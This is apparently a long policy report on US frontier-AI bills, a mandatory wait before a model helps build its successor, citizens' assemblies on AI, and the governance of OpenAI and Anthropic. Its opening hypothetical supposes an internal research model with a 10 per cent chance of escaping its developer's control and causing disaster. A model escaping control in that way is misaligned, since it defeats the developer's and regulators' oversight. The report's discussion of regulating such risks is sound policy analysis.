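Suppose a company uses a new model only in its research division, where the model writes code for its successor. Outside evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model will escape the company's control in the next few months and cause a disaster above the bills' thresholds. The company's safety team puts the chance at 1 per cent.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model on the day the evaluators reported a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The bill covers internal use, and a risk that large is surely both material and already present. Because an order can apply to a single purpose, the Secretary could instead bar the model only from work on its successor. The company would argue for its lower estimate at a hearing after the model had stopped.

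Anthropic's draft also covers use inside the company and includes loss of control on its list. But before the government could stop the model, a judge would have to choose between the two estimates, and might let the company keep using the model in the meantime. The judge would also weigh the company's losses. A 10 per cent chance of $1 billion in damage is an expected loss of $100 million, and losing its best research tool for several months could cost a leading company more than that. A judge who considered only the minimum damage could reasonably refuse the order. The Commerce Department would therefore have to show that a loss of control could do far more harm than the minimum, and that kind of claim is the hardest to prove.

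Under OpenAI's blueprint, nobody outside the company could legally stop the model. The blueprint requires evaluation before public release, and the company does not plan to release the model. Outside assessors would periodically examine internal models and report to CAISI, which could warn policymakers, but the decision would remain with the company. A licence required only for release would not stop the model either. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would at least have given the government a warning.

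### The wait before a model builds its successor

Amodei's essay of 30 November names five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The first three resemble parts of existing bills. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* describes pacing the frontier as a halt to development beyond certain thresholds.

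The newer speed limit would impose a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps to develop future ones, giving people time to study it. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days, applies to any new model that advances the frontier, and exempts safety work.

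The wait would matter more as AI research became faster. If a model could build a better one in 10 days, a company could go through 36 generations in a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. Even if building a successor took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14-day trial. Today, when people still do much of the work and a new model takes months, a company loses less because its older models can go on helping during the wait. Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's trial. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, although they had been volatile since the company went public that month.

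A legally required wait would be hard to enforce from outside, since only someone inside the company can see what it is using a model for. Embedded evaluators could check this, but they would also have to judge what counts as safety work. For instance, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for building other models. A company could also divide one large advance into several small ones and claim that none of them moved the frontier.

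### Federal floors and ceilings

Suppose Congress gave companies 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. If the federal law were a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its deadline. If it were a floor, companies in New York would still have to report within 72 hours, and the federal deadline would apply in states with weaker rules or none.

As first written, the FRONTIER Act barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, though states could still protect children and regulate those who use AI. The June draft would have gone further and frozen for three years state laws on how companies build models. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use such a clause to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's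 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Democrats who lead the party's House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

Trahan's revised bill would set a federal minimum, and so far none of the three main Democratic-led bills would override stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the practical question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective than a federal minimum. A state might set a shorter deadline but count fewer events as incidents. Unless the statute named someone to decide, companies and states would argue about it in court.

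Companies want a federal ceiling on state AI rules so that they can follow one set of rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The trade group CCIA says that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. OpenAI also supports a ceiling on state frontier safety rules once a comprehensive federal law is in place. The case for a single rulebook is reasonable if the federal rules are strong and an agency can update them. Anthropic's draft doesn't meet the second condition because it would replace the state laws with rules that only Congress could change.

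### The case against licensing

A licence requirement applies to harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If an agency had reviewed them one at a time and taken a month for each, it would still have been reviewing the second on 18 November, when the public could otherwise have been using all four. The agency could exempt small updates, but compute thresholds are a poor way to identify them.

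Delay also gives an agency power that it doesn't have to justify. Under a licensing system, an official can block a model by doing nothing, whereas under a system of emergency orders, a model stays in use until an official acts and gives reasons. A president could therefore use licensing to punish an unfriendly company without anyone signing an order. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. The events of summer 2026 make that a serious concern. A rule like OpenAI's, which allows release when the agency misses its deadline, would stop officials from blocking models through delay, but a government that disliked regulation could then let every model through by understaffing the agency.

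Regulators can also come to share the views of the companies they regulate, which is called capture. AI regulators are especially prone to it because so much of the expertise is in the industry. The FRONTIER Act would give the technical work to private evaluators. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But evaluators would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a careless evaluator would risk little beyond losing its licence.

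Le Pogam also complains that established companies can afford "armies of lawyers" and will use the rules to keep others out. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to prevent this by linking its duties to revenue and spending. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes the argument that smaller innovators could then spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape. This protects start-ups, but a developer that falls below either the revenue or the spending limit escapes the outside assessments. A company could therefore spend $20 billion on AI, sell almost nothing and train a dangerous model without being assessed. The Secretary's emergency power would still apply, but the Secretary might not know there was a dangerous model to stop.

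### What Congress can pass before 2029

In November 2026, some opponents of AI development sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to halt it. A headline in *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, mentions the case. Plaintiffs in federal court generally have to show that they face a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when the harm would affect everyone and has not yet happened. If Anthropic's October draft became law as written, a state court could not suspend a model on these grounds.

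Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without help, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans there. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Some Republicans are sympathetic, and 53 per cent of Republican voters in an Annenberg survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Even so, few members of Congress have publicly backed a power to halt models.

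President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His White House doubts any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and it has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The most likely way to get him to sign a bill with federal rules would be to pair them with limits on state laws. A September Senate draft did this by combining a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats now have less reason to accept such a deal because they just won full control of six more state governments, which could pass their own laws.

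Disclosure and audit rules have a better chance of passing. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that both the large developers and safety advocates support them, and the companies accepted outside audits in the White House accord. Congress might attach such rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. Congress will probably have to start again in January, because unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends.

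Even if Trump signed a law that let the government stop models, it might change little at first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an order, and the president can fire the Secretary. The Act requires reports to Congress on the orders issued, but not on evaluators' warnings that the Secretary ignored. The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress enacted it in mid-2027, those measures would take effect around the end of 2028, a few weeks before the next president takes office.

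## Citizens' assemblies and other public input

Under the bills before Congress, officials, judges or the companies themselves would decide whether a model is too dangerous. Voters can influence the officials, as they did in November 2026, but they can't use a vote for a senator to say whether a company should wait 14 days or 90 before using a new model to help build its successor. The European Commission and several AI companies have tried asking the public more directly.

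### How a citizens' assembly works

The most thorough method is the citizens' assembly. Organisers invite thousands of people at random. They then hold a second random draw among those who accept, adjusted so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear and question experts and advocates who disagree with each other, and discuss the arguments in small groups with trained facilitators. They then draft recommendations and vote on them. The process usually takes several weekends, and organisers often pay members for their time.

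The EPFL AI Center organised a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, according to the centre. The centre's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 people chosen by lot made 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control. A separate survey of 734 residents measured opinion before the assembly.

Assembly members have no donors and no seat to defend, and lobbyists cannot build relationships with them years in advance. The second lottery does not correct every bias, though. People who agree to spend weekends discussing AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours, and whoever picks the experts can influence the result.

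In *We need to democratize AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas call for citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account. They were responding to OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days. Four directors had made the decision and barely explained it. Landemore and Tasioulas think the board gave way so easily because it lacked legitimacy, and that a body with a better claim to represent humanity's interests could do more to contain the risks. They also want decision-makers to give reasons, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, and an assembly could be the forum that hears those reasons. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and they could have made the same threat to an assembly.

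### What Ireland and France did with the recommendations

An assembly normally has no power of its own, so its effect depends on what politicians do next. Ireland has the best-known successes. In 2013 a convention of citizens and politicians recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge then recommended legalising abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in 2018. In 2024, however, voters rejected by large margins two constitutional amendments, on the family and on care, that followed another assembly's recommendations. The government had weakened the wording on care that the assembly wanted.

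The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate met over seven long weekends and made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised that the proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulation, but he immediately rejected three, and parliament weakened others. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours.

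*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for government by lot, claims that more than 60 per cent of the French proposals are now policy, but any such figure depends on whether weakened proposals count as policy. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Macron's promise had no legal force, although One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, which calls for public control of AI, describes the French recommendations as "binding".

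### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, that makes such disappointments easier to foresee. It measures how much power over a given kind of decision an authority, such as a company, has transferred to a democratic process. The table applies the scale to decisions about the wait before a new model helps build its successor.

| Level | What the public gains | Example |
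|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company sets the wait itself |
| L1 | Advice | The company asks an assembly how long the wait should be, then decides |
| L2 | A finished decision, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure fixed in advance | The assembly sets 60 days, and the company must follow the procedure to shorten it |
| L3 | A binding decision, if it is legal and feasible | The company cannot shorten the 60 days |
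| L4 | Binding decisions that the company does not choose when to seek | A new assembly meets whenever a model passes a set test |
| L5 | Control over the process | Public bodies that check each other also decide when and how assemblies meet |

A process's level on this scale depends on what the company promised before it saw the result. A company that adopts every recommendation is still at L1 if it was free to ignore them all. The level can also differ between decisions. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts and at L1 for general policy, where it only advises. Macron's promise sounded like at least L2, but he treated the convention as L1. Ireland's assemblies were also at L1, although the referendums that followed were binding.

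A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether anyone could manipulate the process, and whether the public trusts it. If the process lacks these qualities, a company could bind itself to a bad decision.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented trial of public input by a frontier developer is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles for choosing the better of two answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which members of the public supplied the principles.

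The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution could not achieve, such as making the AI report crimes.

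Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers took the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree, multiplied the two chances together, and kept statements scoring above about 0.72. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 85 per cent in the other would score 0.765 and pass. A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 50 per cent in the smaller would score 0.475 and fail, even though almost 80 per cent of all participants agreed with it. This scoring stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority".

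About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. It matched Americans' political opinions less closely, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

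The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. But Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely the model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between those principles. The participants also had little chance to learn or argue with each other. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of deliberation, cites statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as a sign that people did not know enough about the task.

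Ovadya and colleagues think the trial arguably moved Anthropic from L0 to L1, and note that the company used one of the public's principles in a released model. But according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small internal team wrote Claude's new constitution of January 2026 with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public.

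### Trials at OpenAI and Meta

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. The grants did not commit OpenAI to use the results in any decision, so on their own they left the company at L0.

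A later study, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), had more influence. It reports on about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, who ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. To compare their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. The participants, who did not read the Spec, agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time on average. Some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences. People disagreed with the rankings most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

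OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some of them drafted by AI. An internal review adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. Participants had the least influence over the most important rules, because OpenAI said it was less likely to change those at the top of its hierarchy.

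Meta's Community Forums came closer to a citizens' assembly because participants talked to each other. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment on Meta's virtual reality platform. Two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, each had over 1,000 participants and covered generative AI, including what chatbots should tell users and how long companies should keep data. Ovadya and colleagues place the forums at L1 because the results only informed Meta's decisions.

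### A public say over pace and release

In these trials, the companies mostly asked the public how a product should behave. They never asked what they should train, how fast they should go or whether they should release a model. This is understandable, since a company can easily change a chatbot's tone but may lose its lead if an assembly tells it to wait three months. It also means the companies have consulted the public only on decisions that carried little risk for them.

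Public and academic bodies have held broader discussions, but apparently no assembly has yet focused on the development of frontier AI. The Swiss assembly considered AI in general and answered to a research centre that could not implement its proposals. In November 2026 a panel of about 150 randomly selected Europeans gave the Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one of many topics (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*). The Commission says the recommendations will inform its work, so this panel was also L1. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report recommending a permanent assembly for Britain.

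In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) propose a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI development. A shared slowdown depends on each side trusting the others to keep to it. Landemore and Tang argue that embedded evaluators cannot give a rival government this trust, because the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds. They want a body independent of both companies and governments to provide that trust. Such a body might make a slowdown easier to justify in public, but Beijing and Washington would still want their own proof that the other side had stopped.

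### A council to choose model constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a more modest body, a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans serving two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three model constitutions. AI companies, universities and nonprofits could submit candidates, and so could anyone who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI would analyse the submissions but not choose between them. The council would have some financial leverage, because a company would have to train a model on one of the three chosen constitutions to sell it to the federal government.

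Asking citizens to select a text is sensible because judging a finished document is easier than writing one. They would also have three months to prepare, much more than most assemblies get. The council's choice would have consequences, at least for government purchases. On that narrow subject, the council would be at L3, or arguably L4 because a new council would follow automatically every two years.

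The leverage may be weaker than Frazier expects. The Odyssean Institute mentions a $200 million contract between OpenAI and the Defense Department. A contract of that size would be 4 per cent of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion. Companies could also train a separate model just for the government. Frazier accepts this but hopes that other large customers will prefer models that meet the same standard.

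The council would depend heavily on CAISI to help prepare the briefing, test the models and recommend reviews. This is a weakness, because CAISI has no permanent head and a small budget. Since the companies could write most of the candidate constitutions, members might have to choose between three texts that all suited the industry. Even a perfect constitution would govern only how a model behaves, so the council would have no say in how quickly companies built the next model or whether they used it internally first.

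### What polls can and cannot tell lawmakers

In September 2026, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control was an "extremely" or "very" important priority for the government. About as many said the same of protecting American workers, as *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) also reports.

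Regulation has similar support. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a finding that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but notes that they agree much less about how to regulate and whom to trust with it. One Project quotes a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66 per cent supported citizen panels helping to set AI rules, though "helping" could mean anything from L1 to L3.

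These results make it hard to claim that the public wants companies left alone, but they do not show which policy a lawmaker should adopt. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may favour anything from a two-week wait to a permanent ban. Most people in the AP-NORC poll also called economic growth highly important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Because they rated each goal separately, the poll does not show which goals they would give up. In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an interview with Tang, Frazier (2026) similarly treats polls as only a broad guide to how people would judge different proposals.

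An assembly makes its members face those choices, but it is a worse measure of public opinion. Suppose half the population favours a pause. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the share in favour would usually fall between 47 and 53 per cent. Among 40 people it could easily fall anywhere between 35 and 65 per cent, even before they had heard any experts. An assembly's members are also meant to learn, and they become less typical of the public as they do. The rest of the country has not heard the same arguments and may disagree with the result, so an assembly has to publish its reasons as well as its votes.

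### Objections to citizens' assemblies

Critics doubt that ordinary people can handle such a technical subject. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) gives a good answer by dividing the work between assemblies and specialists. An assembly can decide how much risk society should accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they acted properly. It should not diagnose an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which needs fast work by specialists with access to sensitive material. In the earlier example of an internal model, an assembly could not tell whether the chance of disaster was 1 or 10 per cent, but it could decide whether either was acceptable once experts had explained what society would lose by stopping the model.

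Assemblies are also slow. DemocracyNext, which promotes them, counts over 1,000 deliberative assemblies but admits that they are costly, slow and hard to scale. The French convention took about nine months, and a company may release several models in that time, though One Project says an assembly can produce a policy in weeks. An assembly would be a bad way to approve individual releases, but it does not have to examine each model, because a rule about acceptable risk can outlast many of them.

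Company sponsorship is a more serious problem. In the Anthropic and OpenAI trials, the sponsor's staff helped choose the questions, recruit participants and decide which suggestions to use. The Odyssean Institute says OpenAI's programme looked like "market research masquerading as a public good". That is harsh, since OpenAI published its data and its limitations, but participants could not put the company's release schedule on the agenda. An outside organiser with guaranteed funding would help, particularly if participants could add their own questions.

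If an assembly's recommendations are not binding, a company can take credit for consulting people and ignore what they say. But binding recommendations would give power to a few dozen people whom the public did not elect and could not vote out. L2 may therefore be the best place to start. With L2, the company could refuse a recommendation only under rules it had announced beforehand, and those rules could require it to publish its reasons.

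The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right remedy. According to the Odyssean Institute's summary, he thinks participation uses a lot of resources and that it would be better to make government agencies and the executive more democratic. His argument is persuasive for the secret federal review of new models, where published rules and a right of appeal would do more than another survey of a thousand people. But an agency still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and an assembly could advise it on that.

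### One country deciding for others

Anthropic consulted only Americans about a model that people use around the world. OpenAI included people from 19 countries but required them to read English. Organisers can overcome the language problem. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which began in 2021, held four multilingual panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, and Fortune (2023) presented it as a precedent for a global assembly on AI. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in 2026, aims to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance.

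Landemore thinks there may not be time to begin with a global assembly. She would start with a quick consultation through chatbots that already have hundreds of millions of users, follow it with online discussions between people, and finish with national assemblies and a global one. The first stage would leave out people who do not use these chatbots. The chatbots would also summarise the answers, and Landemore cites an Economist investigation that found models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She expects the resulting document to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke.

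A global citizens' assembly that represented everyone equally would have difficulty obtaining the power to bind AI developers. If organisers drew 100 people at random from the whole world, about four would be American and 17 Chinese. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is unlikely to give such an assembly authority over them.

### Whether companies can democratize AI governance

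Even perfect representativeness does not establish where an assembly's authority comes from. Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents" from "agents of democracy" in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. People authorise a democratic agent to make decisions on their behalf, either directly, as when voters elect the European Parliament, or through a body they elected. An agent of democracy only strengthens democratic values such as transparency, inclusion and deliberation.

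AI companies have expertise and market power, but nobody has authorised them to make rules for the public. Erman and Furendal therefore think the companies can at best be agents of democracy, and only if their commitments are more than an attempt to win customers' trust. On this view, Anthropic's constitution experiment and Meta's forums may have helped prepare for democratic governance, but they did not make the companies democratic. The same would apply if a company bound itself to an assembly at L3, because the assembly's power would come from the company, as the Oversight Board's does.

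This conclusion is stricter than that of Ovadya and colleagues, who think companies should experiment now because governments are slow and sometimes undemocratic themselves. The two views are compatible if companies use trials to learn how to run an assembly and a legislature later gives one its mandate. Erman and Furendal point out that, through the Geneva Conventions, states have already delegated authority to a private body, the International Committee of the Red Cross, to monitor how they apply humanitarian law. A parliament could similarly give a citizens' assembly the right to question frontier developers and require them to answer.

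## Company boards, trusts and charters

A company can limit itself through its charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and who elects its directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a duty to humanity into their charters. How much the duty benefits the public depends on who can enforce it and who can change it.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Courts seldom second-guess business decisions, so directors can spend heavily on safety if they can plausibly say that it protects the company in the long run. They have much less freedom to put someone else's interests ahead of the shareholders'. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that the founders of the classified-ads website Craigslist had adopted to protect its community spirit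 from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that directors of a for-profit company cannot openly reject the aim of maximising its value for shareholders.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors consider more than the price.

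Public benefit corporation status does not give the public any rights. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. In a listed company, they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A court will uphold the decision of informed and disinterested directors unless no sensible person would have approved it. The company has to report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. Directors may therefore put safety before profit, but few people can make them do so. Shareholders can also vote to give up the status. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by 2024 without announcing it.

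### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, an arrangement that was about as strong on paper as one of its kind can be.

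In November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so, but many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of some $86 billion, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and had no seat on the board, offered to hire them all. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The episode showed that a board's right to dismiss a chief executive is weak if the staff can take their knowledge to the main investor.

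In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit parent would no longer control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI operates, could have gone to court to stop the change. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed a revised restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

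The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions that include the following:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
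- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Anthropic and OpenAI's company both have public benefit status, but OpenAI's condition on safety goes further. Anthropic's directors have to balance safety against profit, whereas OpenAI's are supposed to disregard profit when making decisions about safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) therefore seems wrong to call Anthropic's status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation.

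The Foundation is the first enforcer of these terms, but its directors would largely be disciplining themselves. When the deal closed, all of them except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to find at least one more Foundation director who was not on the company's board. The attorneys general can investigate and go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Both are elected, so voters in two states have some indirect influence over OpenAI's mission. However, neither office has many AI experts, and a company can dispute which decisions count as safety issues. Large shareholders could also sue, but they have little reason to challenge decisions that increase the company's profits.

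The attorneys general had this leverage only because OpenAI had started as a charity. They could not have demanded the same terms from Meta.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees", rather than a parent charity, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for an initial public offering. The trust holds a single special share that pays nothing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

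Anthropic's trust now appoints four of the company's seven directors, and the seven co-founders effectively control the other three seats, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But the trust may not fully control its fourth seat. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three directors by itself. It nominates a fourth, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent to that director's appointment or removal. If so, neither the trust nor the founders have a majority without that director.

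The public has no part in choosing the trustees. Anthropic picked the first ones, and under the rules it published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the current four: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat is empty. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

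The founders have their own special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. They keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. It lapses only once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

If the trustees wanted Anthropic to hold back a finished model for two months of extra tests and the founders wanted to release it, the trustees could not order the delay. They also could not dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them with people who agreed. If Head Topics is right, that would give them three of seven votes, and the result would depend on a director they could not remove without the founders' help.

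The founders could also try to dissolve the trust, which NPR reports takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore block the dissolution, which may be the trust's best protection. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over a release, founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees. The employees are harder to predict. Many joined because of the mission, but NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, or about $44 million each on average. At OpenAI in 2023, employees with shares to sell sided with the chief executive.

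In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it does not expect the trust's trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their job is to prepare for extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and not simply to be first to market. This limited role is sensible for part-time trustees, but releasing a dangerous model might look like an ordinary commercial decision until something went wrong.

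Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders have gone. Five people who choose each other would then control one of the world's most valuable companies. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a record sale that raised $81.3 billion. The prospectus states that holders of the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. It also warns them that Anthropic's mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense in the near term, and that its safeguards may prove inadequate. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are poor evidence of what Anthropic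 will do. They would, however, make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic had not disclosed the cost of safety.

Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, though some critics, including Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, say the company will now have to obey its shareholders first. The company's bills are a more serious source of pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the share sale. If a long pause cut revenue, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of that capacity.

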